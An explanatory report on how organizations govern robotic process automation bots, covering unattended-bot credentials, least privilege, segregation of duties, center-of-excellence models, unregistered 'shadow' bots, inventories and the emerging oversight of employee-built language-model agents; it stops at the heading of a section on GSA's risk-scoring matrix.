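# How organizations govern software bots, their credentials and their audit trails

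## What unattended bots do and why they need controls

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out a scripted business task by operating existing applications, mostly through the screens a person would use. Practitioners call each automated process a bot. A bot signs in to a program, copies a figure from one window into another, fills in a form, sends an email and signs out, all in a preset order. Companies adopted RPA in the mid-2010s and government agencies a few years later, mostly for clerical work in finance, personnel, purchasing and customer service.

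Many of these bots run with nobody at the screen, using passwords and changing records that end up in an organization's accounts. Organizations therefore give each bot an accountable owner, an account with limited rights and a log, and require approval before its first run. Some organizations now hand similar work to language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses each next step. Most of the older controls depend on somebody having fixed the bot's steps in advance.

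### The parts of an RPA system

A bot's builder lays out the task in a designer tool. Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2015), in *The IT Function and Robotic Process Automation*, compared such tools to flowchart software: the builder drags icons, each standing for a step, onto a canvas and links them, and the tool generates the code. The finished script goes to a physical or virtual machine, where another program carries out the clicks and keystrokes. An orchestrator, a central server, starts each bot at a set time or in response to an event, gives it work and credentials, and records the run. UiPath, a large RPA vendor, sells these parts as Studio, Robot and Orchestrator.

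A bot follows its script and cannot use judgment. *Financial reporting RPA risks and controls*, by the accounting firm Deloitte, distinguishes RPA from machine learning on the grounds that a bot follows a set procedure and cannot learn from patterns in data. This limits the work that bots suit. *Robotic Process Automation in Federal Agencies*, by the CIO Council, a committee of US federal chief information officers, advises agencies to look for repetitive tasks with static rules and little human input, preferably ones that can run in off-peak hours. The fewest people are around to notice a problem during those hours.

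### Attended and unattended bots

An attended bot assists a person at their desk. That person starts it, and it runs in their session under their account. An unattended bot starts from a schedule or trigger and runs on its own machine with nobody present.

UiPath uses expense reports to explain the difference between attended and unattended bots. An attended bot can fill in and submit an employee's report, using credentials that the employee knows and types in. It should not also approve the report, because the employee could pause it just after it signed in with an approver's rights and then approve anything. UiPath's rule is therefore that an attended bot must never have permissions its user lacks. An unattended bot handles approval instead. It signs in by itself, checks each report against a rule such as a maximum amount, and approves those that pass. An administrator supplies the credentials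 for approval, and the bot's developer only refers to them in the script.

An attended bot can use its user's identity, but an unattended bot needs its own, and UiPath recommends an account dedicated to software. The bot usually needs a password for the machine as well as for the business application. Windows can run a background task without a personal login, but that session has no screens, so a bot that relies on clicking through screens can't work there.

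UiPath also recommends unattended bots for operations that need elevated permissions. Customers who follow this advice will tend to give the widest access to the bots that nobody watches.

### An invoice bot and the clerk before it

An unattended bot that reads supplier invoices and enters them in a company's accounting system is an ordinary example. Hunt, writing for the audit firm Grant Thornton, lists invoice processing among the simple uses of RPA, and the CIO Council includes invoice management among the jobs that agencies could automate.

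A clerk in the accounts-payable office used to do this work. The clerk opened the mailbox, read the supplier's name, invoice number and amount, looked up the purchase order, and typed the details into the accounting system. Willcocks and colleagues call such jobs "swivel chair" processes, because a person takes information from one system, applies some rules to it, and turns to enter the result in another. The bot follows the same steps. At two in the morning, say, the orchestrator starts it on a virtual machine and releases a password. The bot signs in to the accounting system, processes the night's invoices one at a time, sets aside those its rules do not cover, and signs out.

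When a clerk did the work, several checks existed that nobody had to build. A manager assigned the work and could see, by walking past, whether it was going badly. The clerk's login carried a name, so an odd ledger entry led back to somebody who could explain it, and the company would normally close the login when that person left. A colleague approved the payment and might query an amount that looked wrong. A good deal also depended on the clerk's attention, which no control manual lists.

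Suppose a supplier redesigns its invoice so that the subtotal before tax appears where the total used to be. A clerk would probably notice this on the first invoice. A bot that reads the amount from that position will enter the wrong figure for every invoice from that supplier until a person notices or a check in the script stops it. The colleague who approves payments in the morning then has a whole night's entries to review, and the errors can be hard to spot because every entry looks tidy and many are correct.

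### How bots got past the IT department

A conventional software project needs a budget, programmers and a connection to the systems that hold the data, and each of these gives the IT department an occasion to ask who will run the software and what it may access. An RPA project can do without most of them. Like staff, the bot signs in with an ID and password and uses the ordinary screens, so nobody has to alter the underlying systems. Willcocks and colleagues class RPA as "lightweight" IT, a term for software that business departments typically adopt outside the IT department's control, and report that staff with no programming experience can learn to automate a process within a few weeks. In *Process Mining and RPA*, the computer scientist Wil van der Aalst calls RPA "the poor man's workflow management solution" because its lower cost makes it worthwhile to automate routine work that would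 never have justified a conventional project.

*Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes a 2010 trial at the British mobile operator, in which consultants from the vendor Blue Prism configured a bot to move customers' numbers to new SIM cards. The bot had its own logon and password. It processed so many transactions so quickly that the company's fraud and security team went looking for an intruder. The team traced the activity to Wayne Butterfield, the head of back-office services, who nearly lost his job over it. Butterfield later told the story as proof that the idea worked, but it also shows that a bot was working inside the company's systems without the security team knowing whose it was.

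The company's IT team doubted the product and argued that a process-management system it already owned could do the same job. Both approaches worked, and both took two or three weeks to set up. They differed in cost. The IT team's route needed developers, and O2 projected that it might take up to three years to pay back, against ten months for RPA. For RPA, the back office simply moved some of its own process-improvement staff to the new task, with no effect on its budget. A manager who needs no new money has one fewer person to ask. (Blue Prism sponsored this research, and the financial figures come from a satisfied customer. The account of the security alarm is easier to trust, since it flatters nobody much.)

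By 2024 auditors had a fairly settled explanation for poorly controlled bots. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024) blames the qualities that sold robotic process automation (RPA), which are ease of use, low cost and little need for integration, for bots that people set up ad hoc and nobody properly oversees. The paper was written for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), the private body behind a widely used framework for internal control. The underlying research drew on interviews with auditors, IT specialists and others who work with RPA, who reported security weaknesses, uncontrolled growth in the number of bots, and the loss of knowledge about how a process works. Some years after the invoice bot takes over, there may be nobody left in the office who remembers how to enter invoices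 by hand, or why a certain supplier needs special treatment. Interviews can identify such problems but are less suited to measuring how often they occur.

In August 2018, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, encouraged US agencies to use RPA. In memorandum M-18-23, *Shifting From Low-Value to High-Value Work*, Mulvaney (2018) told 24 major agencies to cut needless compliance work and administrative costs, and named RPA as one way to do so. The CIO Council later described this as a direction to introduce such technologies, but Mulvaney wrote only that the agencies' reforms "may include" RPA, alongside shared services and fewer reports. Still, he asked the agencies to report progress twice a year, where feasible in staff hours moved to more valuable work, a figure that a bot program can produce quickly.

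### Errors at the speed of software

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government, started its bot program in the same year. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), bots can perform thousands of read, write and deletion actions at high speed, which makes it hard to spot an error in the logic before it does serious damage. In the auditors' hypothetical example, a bot deletes or overwrites thousands of records before the agency knows it has a problem.

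By April 2015, O2 was putting between 400,000 and 500,000 transactions a month through 15 automated processes, an average of roughly 30,000 per process. A faulty rule that affected every transaction in one average process would spoil about 7,000 of them in a week. The number of machines running the process doesn't change this, because they all run the same script. O2 counted more than 160 "robots" at the time, but Blue Prism uses "robot" to mean one software license, so that figure measures capacity more than the variety of work.

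Advocates of RPA fairly point out that people often make mistakes too. The CIO Council describes bots as more predictable and consistent than staff, and recommends them for tasks with high error rates. A clerk's typing errors are scattered and mostly small. A correct script eliminates them, but a faulty one repeats the same error every time it runs. That error is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but the damage accumulates until then. The risk therefore depends much more on how long a mistake can continue than on the total number of mistakes, and for an unattended bot that time depends on the controls around it.

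### What auditors mean by controls

Auditors have long distinguished between preventive controls, which stop an error or fraud from happening, and detective controls, which find it afterwards. An accounting system that refuses any invoice above the amount on the purchase order is using a preventive control, while an accountant who compares the night's entries with the original invoices the next morning is using a detective one. The US Government Accountability Office, which sets the rules on internal control for federal agencies, put more emphasis on prevention in the latest revision of its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). The case for prevention is stronger with bots because they work fast, and a bot that is reviewed only in the morning can repeat a mistake all night.

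Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. The invoice bot has to read the invoice mailbox, look up purchase orders and create invoice entries. It does not need to create suppliers, change a supplier's bank details or release payments. Companies could be a little careless about this with clerks, because a clerk with too much access would still hesitate before deleting the supplier list, but a bot will carry out any faulty instruction in its script that its account permits.

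Segregation of duties splits a transaction between people so that no one person can both commit and conceal an error or fraud. In the accounts office, one employee enters the invoice and another approves the payment. To steal with a false invoice, the first would need the second to help or be careless. UiPath applies the same principle to software when it warns against submitting and approving an expense report in one attended bot. The principle is harder to apply when bots take over both halves of a transaction, because two accounts don't prove that two people were involved, and one developer may have written both scripts.

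IT general controls govern who has access to systems, how programs change and how machines run from day to day. Every other check depends on them. The limit on invoice amounts doesn't work if a developer can edit the script or the limit unnoticed. With RPA, such a change can happen in the script, the machine it runs on or the orchestrator, as well as in the accounting system. Protiviti, a consulting firm, advises that the RPA platform and its bots both need their own general controls, especially over security and changes.

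The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) requires companies listed in the United States to report on their internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks that keep their published accounts accurate. SOX applies to the invoice bot because each invoice the bot enters becomes a debt in the company's books. Protiviti suggests identifying such "SOX bots" while a company is still choosing what to automate, since external auditors will examine them more closely than other bots.

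## Centers of excellence and the division of responsibility

Someone has to decide which rights the invoice bot gets, test each change to its script, and explain its wrong entries to the finance director. Many organizations give much of this work to a center of excellence, a team that sets standards for their bots and often builds and runs them too.

*Managing Robotic Process Automation* (Kämäräinen, 2018), a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, lists the roles in a center of excellence. A sponsor, a champion and a change manager win support for bots across the organization. Analysts, architects, developers and infrastructure engineers build the bots, and supervisors and support staff keep them running. One person may hold several of these roles, so a center need not be large.

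### Who decides at each step of a bot's life

The center seldom owns the work that a bot does. For the invoice bot, the process owner would be the manager who answers for paying suppliers, probably the head of accounts payable. The system owner is responsible for the accounting system that the bot signs in to. A platform administrator runs the orchestrator, and a security officer judges whether the bot's access is acceptable. The decisions would fall roughly like this:

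| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | A department proposes a task, or analysts go looking for one | The process owner asks, and the center agrees to study the task |
| Selection | An analyst weighs the cost of building, licenses and upkeep against the expected benefit | The center or a steering group ranks the proposals |
| Building | An analyst maps the task with the staff who do it, and a developer writes and tests the script | The process owner confirms the rules, and the developer chooses how to carry them out |
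| Running | The bot goes into production and works to a schedule | The system owner and security officer agree to its access, and the platform administrator releases it |
| Support | A developer repairs the script when a screen or a rule changes | The system owner decides when the application changes, and the process owner decides how urgent the repair is |
| Retirement | The administrator cancels the schedule and closes the bot's account | The process owner, with the center's advice |

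Organizations easily forget the system owner. A bot can fail when the accounting system's screens change, so somebody has to warn the center before each update. At the company Kämäräinen studied, the local IT departments took little part in the bot program, and RPA developers had to do infrastructure, support and security work that IT could have done more efficiently.

Retirement is also easy to neglect, and Kämäräinen's description of a bot's life stops at maintenance. People complain when a bot they rely on breaks, but not when a bot becomes useless, even though its account still works.

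Job titles vary a good deal between organizations. *Governing Robotic Process Automation in the Public Sector* (Güner, Han and Juell-Skielse, 2026) studied a Turkish city government and two Swedish universities. The universities have coordinators who assess proposed tasks, controllers who monitor the bots and handle exceptions, and a technical coordinator who oversees the bots' authorizations. A steering group handles priorities and budgets. The Turkish municipality has no RPA job titles, and its IT manager, analysts, developers and testers share the work.

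### Centralized programs

In a centralized program, one unit, such as the IT department or a center of excellence, chooses the tasks and builds, approves and runs the bots. It is also responsible for failures, so a department with a broken bot knows whom to call. Departments explain how their work is done but make few of the decisions.

The Turkish municipality, which has about 12,000 staff, has worked this way since it adopted RPA at the end of 2019. The chief information officer must approve every project. Staff anywhere in the organization can suggest tasks, sometimes at hackathons, but the IT department ranks the suggestions by its own criteria.

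Several of the municipality's eight automated processes depend on websites that national ministries run and can change at any time. A manager at the firm that supplied the RPA software explained that when a ministry redesigns a page, somebody has to revise every process that uses it. This is a fair argument for centralization, because a single team with a complete list of bots can find the affected ones quickly. The municipality's IT department was formally responsible for the bots, but it could not always repair them quickly because it had little development expertise of its own and relied on the outside supplier.

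Centralized programs can also become a bottleneck. In *The impact of the Center of Excellence governance*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Lioliou (2020) attributes this to departments' limited knowledge of what bots can do. Departments are then poor at spotting suitable tasks, so a central team has to look for those tasks in offices where it has never worked.

### Decentralized programs

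In a decentralized program, each department finds, builds, approves and runs its own bots, perhaps with a little central help, and answers for them when they fail. The people who know the invoices, for example, write the rules for the invoice bot, and they can start without waiting for another team. However, departments that work separately tend to buy duplicate hardware, set different standards and solve the same problem several times, and nobody is well placed to say how many bots the organization has.

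One of the Swedish universities began in this way in 2022. The rule, its project manager said, was that anyone who wanted a bot could have one but had to build it. A librarian and a finance officer were among those who learned how. The finance officer came to think that the university needed a central team to decide which bots would serve it best. As the pilot ended, the university was planning a center of excellence in its finance department.

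Lioliou describes a more permanent version at a large Dutch bank. The bank's center of excellence supplies infrastructure and advice, and the bank trains its business teams to build the bots themselves. Staff still gave different accounts of who did what, with one saying the center's engineers built the bots and another saying the center mostly helped other teams build them. Both may be right about their own part of the bank, but anyone reporting a failed bot would first have to find out which account applied.

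Lioliou classes this bank as decentralized. Güner and colleagues might well call it federated, because they use that word when a central unit provides standards and resources while departments keep some autonomy. Because studies define these labels differently, a finding about federated programs in one study may not hold for those in another.

### Federated programs

In most accounts of a federated program, a central team sets standards and runs a shared platform, and departments or country offices build bots on it. Developers work close to the people who know the process, while the central team controls the machines. When a bot fails, the fault may lie with the central team or with the department or country office that built the bot.

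Kämäräinen interviewed eight people at a multinational information technology company that had precisely divided the work on its software bots. A "hub" in the group's IT department ran the platform, negotiated licenses and organized training. A "spoke" in each country looked for suitable tasks and built the bots. Only the hub could put a bot into production, and the business department that had ordered the bot owned it from then on. A failure could therefore involve the department that owned the process, the spoke that knew the script and the hub that controlled the machine.

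This arrangement let developers in different countries compare methods and solve problems together, and the spokes didn't have to learn how to maintain a platform. The company had yet to see two larger benefits. It expected to save money by buying licenses in bulk, but had not done so on a large scale. It also kept a shared library so that developers could reuse parts of one another's bots, but each country's bots worked with different systems, and one interviewee knew of only one component that another country had reused.

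The main complaint was delay. Spoke developers could not test their own bots in the last environment before production. The hub would report a fault, a developer would fix it within a couple of hours, and the bot would then wait days for its next test. In some cases the hub spent five weeks repeating the spoke's tests. Staff tried 20 times to arrange meetings about technical problems and held two. On the shared platform, a change to one country's IT systems also stopped another country's bot.

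Six of the eight interviewees worked for a spoke, so this is largely the builders' opinion of the people who checked their work. The manager of the group-wide program defended the restrictions, arguing that if anyone besides administrators could access the production environment, somebody would eventually make a very expensive mistake. An auditor would probably agree, since developers who can release their own scripts can also skip the tests. The five weeks of repeated tests are much harder to defend because they delayed the bots and checked nothing new.

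The company had also been slow to settle who did what, so at first some tasks that fell between the hub and the local IT departments didn't get done. It later defined the roles more clearly, which helped, although interviewees expected to need more people in supervisory roles as the number of bots grew. They also wanted a separate machine template for each country, because every change to the shared one forced all the countries to retest their bots. Still, none of them wanted a fully centralized program.

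### What the center measures

The division of responsibility may also affect how an organization judges its bots. Lioliou interviewed 17 people in the spring of 2020, at the decentralized Dutch bank and a second one with a federated program. The federated bank's center advised departments on their plans and ran the finished bots centrally. Both centers judged bots by the working hours they saved, their reliability, the reduction in risk and their value to the business. The federated center also considered employee satisfaction, while the decentralized one considered budgets.

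Lioliou concludes that the governance model shapes the measures, with the decentralized center leaning towards technical ones. The two lists of measures overlap so much that they only weakly support this conclusion. Experience could explain the difference just as well, because one center was much newer than the other, and Lioliou found that the older one was moving from hours saved towards measures such as employee satisfaction. Lioliou wrote the thesis during an internship at the consulting firm Accenture, whose executives helped classify each bank's model, though the interviews broadly supported their classification.

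Several staff at the decentralized bank first told Lioliou that they had no performance measures for bots, but then named some. One manager said that the bank estimated how much time a bot would save before building it but, as far as the manager knew, did not measure the result afterwards. An organization that doesn't check whether its bots are still worth running has little evidence for deciding which ones to retire.

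Staff at both banks also described their bots as unattended, but said that somebody had to log them in or start them, in some cases every morning. Whichever model the bank has chosen, it needs to assign this small job to someone and have a substitute for when that person is on vacation.

### Whether to start with a central team

Organizations new to RPA are often told to start with a centralized team and federate later, once departments have learned to build bots safely. There is a sensible argument for this. Güner and colleagues draw on Borghoff and Plattfaut (2022), who associate central control with inexperienced departments, because these need guidance and protection from risk. They associate local control with experienced departments.

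Experience is only one of six factors in that scheme. The others are whether business or IT staff lead the program, how complex the systems are, how much departments differ, whether security or innovation comes first, and how widely the organization uses bots. These factors can conflict, and when they do, the list gives a manager no clear answer. The Swedish universities had little experience, which favors central control, but their finance staff led the work and their bots used only internal systems, both of which favor local control.

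Several organizations followed a different order. At Kämäräinen's company, a few employees first automated their own work. The Finnish business then beat a savings target worth millions in 2017, and after successes like these the group began building a shared platform. O2's trial had also started in the back office.

Nordea, a large Nordic bank, seems to have followed a similar path. In SSON's *Why is Robotics so in Favor?*, an interview on a trade website, the bank's head of retail RPA said that retail banking had started first and a bank-wide capability was now following. Nordea's *More time for the human touch thanks to robotics* describes a "satellite" robotics team that its Transaction Banking unit set up after pilots elsewhere in the bank. Digital Workforce (2019), a supplier to Nordea since 2015, presents the bank's center of excellence as a way to standardize methods and spread knowledge.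 All three accounts come from people with a stake in the program's success, though they have little reason to misstate the order of events.

The Turkish municipality started with central control. It then planned to set up a separate automation unit within the IT department, which would keep control central.

The usual advice may still be right despite this pattern. A successful pilot gives managers a reason to pay for a center, so centers would tend to follow pilots even if it were better to start with a center. The early bots may also have done harm that a central team would have prevented, and interviews about a program's growth are a poor way to find that out.

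Much of the support for particular models comes from firms that sell RPA software or advice about it. Lioliou's summary of the three models' strengths and weaknesses relies partly on Deloitte and on interviews at Accenture. Kämäräinen quotes the software vendor Pegasystems in favor of a central team that supports several local ones. Academic work is less definite. According to Kämäräinen, Willcocks and colleagues reported in 2015 that organizations had used RPA successfully under all three models. *A governance model for managing Robotics Process Automation (RPA)*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a void in the academic literature on the subject.

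*Governance models for robotic process automation* (Kedziora and Penttinen, 2020) is a teaching case, also about Nordea. The bank's managers discuss their program, and students weigh the possible models. The case is therefore a good guide to the decisions involved, but it does not test which model works best.

The studies by Kämäräinen, Lioliou, and Güner and colleagues rest on 41 interviews at six organizations. None compares rates of error, outages or security incidents under different models, which a manager choosing a model would most want to know. Güner and colleagues say they did not set out to compare their cases systematically. They also treat the two Swedish universities as a single case, which makes the move from local experiments to a center look tidier than it was. The university that let everybody build bots was still planning its center, while the other had formed one as it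 introduced its first bots.

Interviews like these are good for finding where work gets stuck, and the findings here are fairly consistent. Bots were delayed, or tasks went undone, when it was unclear who could release a bot or who had the skills to repair it. This happened under central control in Turkey and under a federated model at Kämäräinen's company. Settling those two questions for each bot probably matters more than the choice of model, and an organization can do it before it has a center of excellence.

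### New tools for existing teams

Some centers have begun to look at tools other than scripted bots. Staff at the Swedish universities, whom Güner and colleagues interviewed between November 2023 and April 2024, said they were considering Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and automation features already built into their financial systems. One said the range of tools had become much broader as AI developed.

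These interviews record a change in the team's remit, with the finance staff who had assessed proposals for bots starting to assess language-model tools as well. Considering ChatGPT is still far from letting an agent enter invoices overnight. But a coordinator who used to ask whether a task followed fixed rules would presumably now have to decide which kind of tool it needed, and whether the center had anyone who could support it.

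## Bots built by business staff and bots nobody registered

Citizen developers are employees outside the IT department who build automations for their own work. At a Swedish university, a librarian and a finance officer learned to build bots in a pilot with a project manager, so somebody knew what they were building. Other employees build bots without telling anyone, perhaps because a bot made from a few recorded clicks doesn't seem worth reporting.

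### How a bot loses its owner

Suppose a clerk in accounts payable builds a bot to enter invoices. The bot runs under her own login, so nobody has to approve a new account. It works well, and colleagues start sending her their invoices too. A year later, the office depends on the bot at month-end, and the clerk takes a job elsewhere. Her colleagues don't know which suppliers the bot treats differently or which systems it can open.

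Whether a bot keeps working after its builder leaves depends partly on the builder's old account. Microsoft's Power Automate lets office staff build automations called flows. According to Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization*, a flow without a valid owner may fail if its connections depend on the departed employee's account. People notice the disruption when a flow fails, but a flow whose connections still work can keep running with nobody responsible for it.

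Colleagues may have trouble finding a flow after the person who built it leaves. In *Find an old flow created by another team member*, a thread on a Microsoft forum, a team wanted to recover one from a former colleague. The reply explained that a flow belongs to the account that created it unless the owner adds others, so it may disappear from everyone else's view when the company closes that account. Administrators have other ways to find it. azurecurve's blog post *New Functionality In Microsoft Power Automate 2024 Wave 2* (2024) reports Microsoft's plan to show them a list of orphaned flows, including each flow's last owner and the days since it last ran. Administrators could then turn a flow off or give it to somebody else, though the new owner would still have to work out its rules.

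### The older problem of spreadsheets

Offices had the same trouble with spreadsheets. In Hurst's *Q&A* (2023), the accounting researcher Nathan Waddoups compares bots to much more powerful versions of Excel macros, which are recorded steps that automate spreadsheet work.

*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) analyzed 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures between 1995 and 2026. In one, organizers ran the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, about 37 meters short of its advertised 2,400 meters. Experienced staff had known that the spreadsheet of starting positions needed an informal correction, but after they left, their successors used it uncorrected.

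Thorne and Collins attribute 71 of the 121 spreadsheet failures to ordinary mistakes in formulas, data entry and data handling, and only 10 to poor governance, which includes uncontrolled spreadsheets and dependence on one person. The governance count is probably too low, because they put each failure in a single category, so a typing error that nobody checked counts only as a typing error. Their cases come mostly from press reports, so they can't be used to estimate how often spreadsheets fail.

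Companies were slow to control spreadsheets even when the law gave them a reason to. Coster, Leon and colleagues (2011), in *Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice*, surveyed 38 US public companies working on SOX compliance. Of the 24 that answered a question about policy, 21 had no policy specific to spreadsheets. Eighteen of 23 used at least as many spreadsheets in financial reporting as before the law. The sample is small and came partly from professional groups and personal contacts, but most respondents who gave a job title worked in internal audit and should have known the answer. Coster and colleagues also cite a count of 113 annual reports, from 77 companies between 2004 and mid-2008, that disclosed serious control failures involving spreadsheets.

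A forgotten unattended bot keeps signing in and changing records, unlike a forgotten spreadsheet, which does nothing until somebody opens it. But a bot that runs through an orchestrator leaves a record there, which should make it easier to find than a file on somebody's laptop.

### Interviews on the "dark side" of RPA

The COSO paper's warnings about poorly overseen bots come from a study by Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024), *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*. According to Accounting Today's *Researchers identify key robotic process automation challenges*, they interviewed 26 people involved with RPA at one Fortune 500 company, then asked 16 chief audit executives, 22 IT audit specialists and the company's external auditors to review the findings.

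Several interviewees said the company could not track all its bots because some were not registered with the IT department. One leader knew of 185 bots and admitted there might be more. Another participant said the external auditor had found bots that were material to the audit but unknown to the company's financial reporting team.

The interviewees' security concerns included fraud and the theft of bots' passwords. They also described bots that kept producing bad data after a process had changed. They worried about losing knowledge as staff forgot the manual work and as the people who had built or managed bots left without documenting them. The researchers also found that companies use bots to patch poor processes they should redesign, and underestimate the cost of monitoring and securing the bots.

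Evidence from one company can't show how common these problems are. The outside reviewers' comments make it more likely that other companies have similar problems, but it is an auditor's job to look for control failures, and the reviewers were commenting on a list the researchers had already drawn up. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* refers to interviews with professionals from various companies, which describes the reviewers better than the original 26.

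Kogan, Kokina and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 managers of RPA programs for *RPA in Accounting Risk and Internal Control* and found specialized monitoring and risk assessments for accounting bots. Program managers can describe the bots in their programs but are poorly placed to know about bots outside them.

### Finding bots and keeping an inventory

In their paper for COSO, Eulerich and colleagues recommend keeping a central inventory of unattended bots and regularly comparing it with the bots actually in use. That comparison needs a source independent of the inventory, such as the orchestrator's records, software licenses or the departments.

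*Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008) describes how a mid-sized international bank tried to list the critical spreadsheets, databases and programs its staff had built, after external auditors criticized its dependence on complex spreadsheets. A project team sent every manager a form to fill in. Getting replies took a lot of effort, and managers listed too many applications or too few. Several highly critical ones appeared on nobody's list because nobody felt they owned them. Staff had used some applications for so long that they no longer thought of them as applications.

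Software can do some of the searching. Microsoft's Center of Excellence Starter Kit, a free set of tools for administrators, searches a company's Microsoft systems and records the apps and flows it finds. Microsoft's *Before setting up the CoE Starter Kit* warns of performance problems with one search method above 10,000 items. Microsoft also acknowledges that the kit's inventory skips some developer environments and misses the desktop flows (bots that work through the screen) in them. An employee may well be trying out a first bot in one of these environments. *Power Platform Governance Enterprise Framework 2026*, by the consulting firm EPC Group, says Microsoft no longer actively maintains the kit and has moved its main functions into the administrators' own software.

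Searches like these cover one vendor's products. If a bot from another vendor runs under a clerk's login, its activity appears in the accounting system as the clerk's. At O2, the security team noticed a bot only because it worked so fast.

Chambers and Hamill asked for each application's name, owner, tool, number of users, type of use and complexity, how often it changed and whether anybody checked it. Eulerich and colleagues add its purpose, location, version and assigned responsibilities. For the invoice bot, a combined record might look like this:

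| Field | Entry | Who keeps it current |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Enters supplier invoices, which feed the published accounts | Process owner |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable and a named substitute | Process owner, with a yearly check by the center |
| Location and version | The virtual machine and the script now in production | Platform administrator |
| Connections | Invoice mailbox, purchase orders, accounting system | Developer, at each change |
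| Testing | Who tested the script, when and how | Center of excellence |
| Last run | Date and result | Orchestrator, automatically |

Dates that software records automatically are the easiest to keep accurate. The owner's name is more likely to be out of date, because people change jobs and nobody thinks to update the inventory. At the bank, managers had to keep their own lists current, and the team relied on the threat of internal audit sanctions to make them do it. An inventory that covers only unattended bots would also omit the clerk's bot as long as she started it herself, even if the whole office depended on it.

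### Separating personal automations from shared ones

If an inventory described every employee's shortcut in full detail, the important bots would be hard to find. EPC Group's *Power Platform CoE Governance Guide* recommends one environment for personal productivity, with no business-critical apps in it. But a bot that a clerk builds for personal use can become business-critical without anyone recording the change.

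Microsoft's kit tries to detect that change from how widely people use an app. Microsoft's *Governance components* says the kit emails the maker of any app that is open to more than 20 users or to at least one group, and asks for a business justification. *Setup governance components* lists 30 launches in 30 days as another default trigger.

These figures measure popularity, which is a poor guide to harm. An employee who opened an unshared app once each working day to calculate payments would never reach 30 launches. Thorne and Collins found that the damage from a spreadsheet error depends on the decisions based on the spreadsheet, and rarely on the size of the error. The bank's criteria take more account of those decisions. They would have covered the clerk's bot from its first day, because they applied to any application that served financial or regulatory reporting, ran a core business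 function, informed major spending or revenue decisions, went outside the bank, or could materially affect the accounts.

### Limiting which data connections employees combine

Tools such as Power Automate use connectors, ready-made links to services such as email or a customer database. In EPC Group's guide, the center of excellence decides which connectors employees may use. The combination of connectors often matters more than any single one. An employee may have good reason to read the customer list and to email people outside the company, but an automation that does both can send the list to anyone. An administrator can forbid that combination and still allow each connector separately.

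This control is much less effective for bots that use ordinary screens. The clerk's bot can copy a figure from one window and paste it into another without a connector, so its limits have to be set through the account it uses.

### Training and handing a bot over

Many employees have never learned to check what they build. At the bank Chambers and Hamill describe, more than 70 people attended three training sessions on Excel. All used it regularly, but only five had ever taken a course in it, and none knew about its formula-auditing function. The bank's steering committee agreed that bus drivers need a stricter license than car drivers, but was uncomfortable about certifying the people who ran critical spreadsheets. Seven employees took a pilot course and examination, and two months later all said it had changed how they worked, though nobody reported whether they made fewer errors.

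Advice alone has often failed. In November 2023 the UK's data protection regulator warned public bodies to stop releasing original spreadsheets in response to information requests, because the files can contain hidden personal data. Thorne and Collins list several public bodies that released them anyway.

Once people other than its builder depend on a bot, someone with professional skills should probably take it over. The bank told managers to bring critical applications up to a minimum standard or move the work into its main systems. Managers could seldom move the work soon because the IT department had a long queue. Meeting the standard could be just as hard. One spreadsheet, which compared trading records with the ledger, relied on a 400-line recorded macro followed by heavy manual editing, so the team had to rebuild it before anyone could control it. A handover is much easier while the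 builder still works at the organization.

The bank's project stopped early. After changes among its executives, neither the IT department nor the operational risk department would coordinate the work.

### Restriction and open access

People who oppose tight restrictions argue that staff build their own tools because the IT department's queue is too long, and that a ban leaves a clerk with the same invoices to process and a reason to hide her bot. *Governance of Spreadsheets through Spreadsheet Change Reviews* (2012) makes a milder case, that excessive restrictions deprive an organization of what makes spreadsheets useful. It proposes that colleagues review most spreadsheets and that a critical few get closer checks with specialized tools. Coster and colleagues agree that users tend to resist controls on what they build. This resistance makes it plausible that bans lead staff to hide their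 automation, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Open access has a clearer record of producing tools that nobody lists, both at the bank and at the company in the "dark side" interviews. Even a complete inventory would not ensure that the registered bots are built well. *How do you audit a robot?*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, notes that departments build robots to different standards and don't all know the correct procedures.

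Chambers and Hamill proposed a modest restriction that would give staff advanced tools only if they asked through their managers. Managers would then at least know who was building things. The IT department didn't want the administrative work. Chambers and Hamill also wanted evidence of how much such limits reduce risk and convenience, but said they could not provide any.

Without that evidence, organizations should probably make registration quick and reserve strict limits for the accounts and connections that could do the most damage. An employee who registers a bot and then sees the IT department shut it down is unlikely to register another.

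### Agents that employees build or connect

Employees can now use similar tools to build language-model agents or connect them to company data. Hexaware, an IT services firm with an interest in the subject, warns in *The CoE Starter Kit Is Retiring* that automation by business staff is spreading into AI-built tools faster than oversight can follow. It is unclear how many employees build or connect agents without approval. Hexaware quotes a Gartner forecast that the market for low-code tools, which need little programming, will reach $58.2 billion in 2029, but sales figures don't measure how many agents companies have failed to notice.

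Thorne and Collins expect AI to worsen the loss of knowledge in spreadsheets, because staff may use formulas they never understood. The same could happen with bots. An employee who asks a language model to write a bot may not know its rules even when it is new, whereas the clerk knew her bot's rules until she left.

Companies can find some agents with the tools they use for other automations. The inventory in Microsoft's kit includes chatbots, and by default the kit prompts a chatbot's maker for a business justification once the chatbot has been launched 50 times. The kit misses chatbots in the same developer environments where it misses desktop flows. An agent that an employee runs through an outside service would not appear in the inventory, so the company would have to look elsewhere, for instance at the permissions employees have granted to outside applications.

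## Risk scoring, approval and change control

Once an organization knows which bots it has, it must decide how closely to control each one. A bot that changes employees' bank details needs more scrutiny than one that copies public figures onto a map. A security office that treats them alike will probably spend too much time on the map bot and too little on the one that changes bank details.

GSA has published a points system that federal agencies can use to sort bots by the harm they could do. Its published procedure for approving its own bots sorts them differently.

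### The federal scoring matrix

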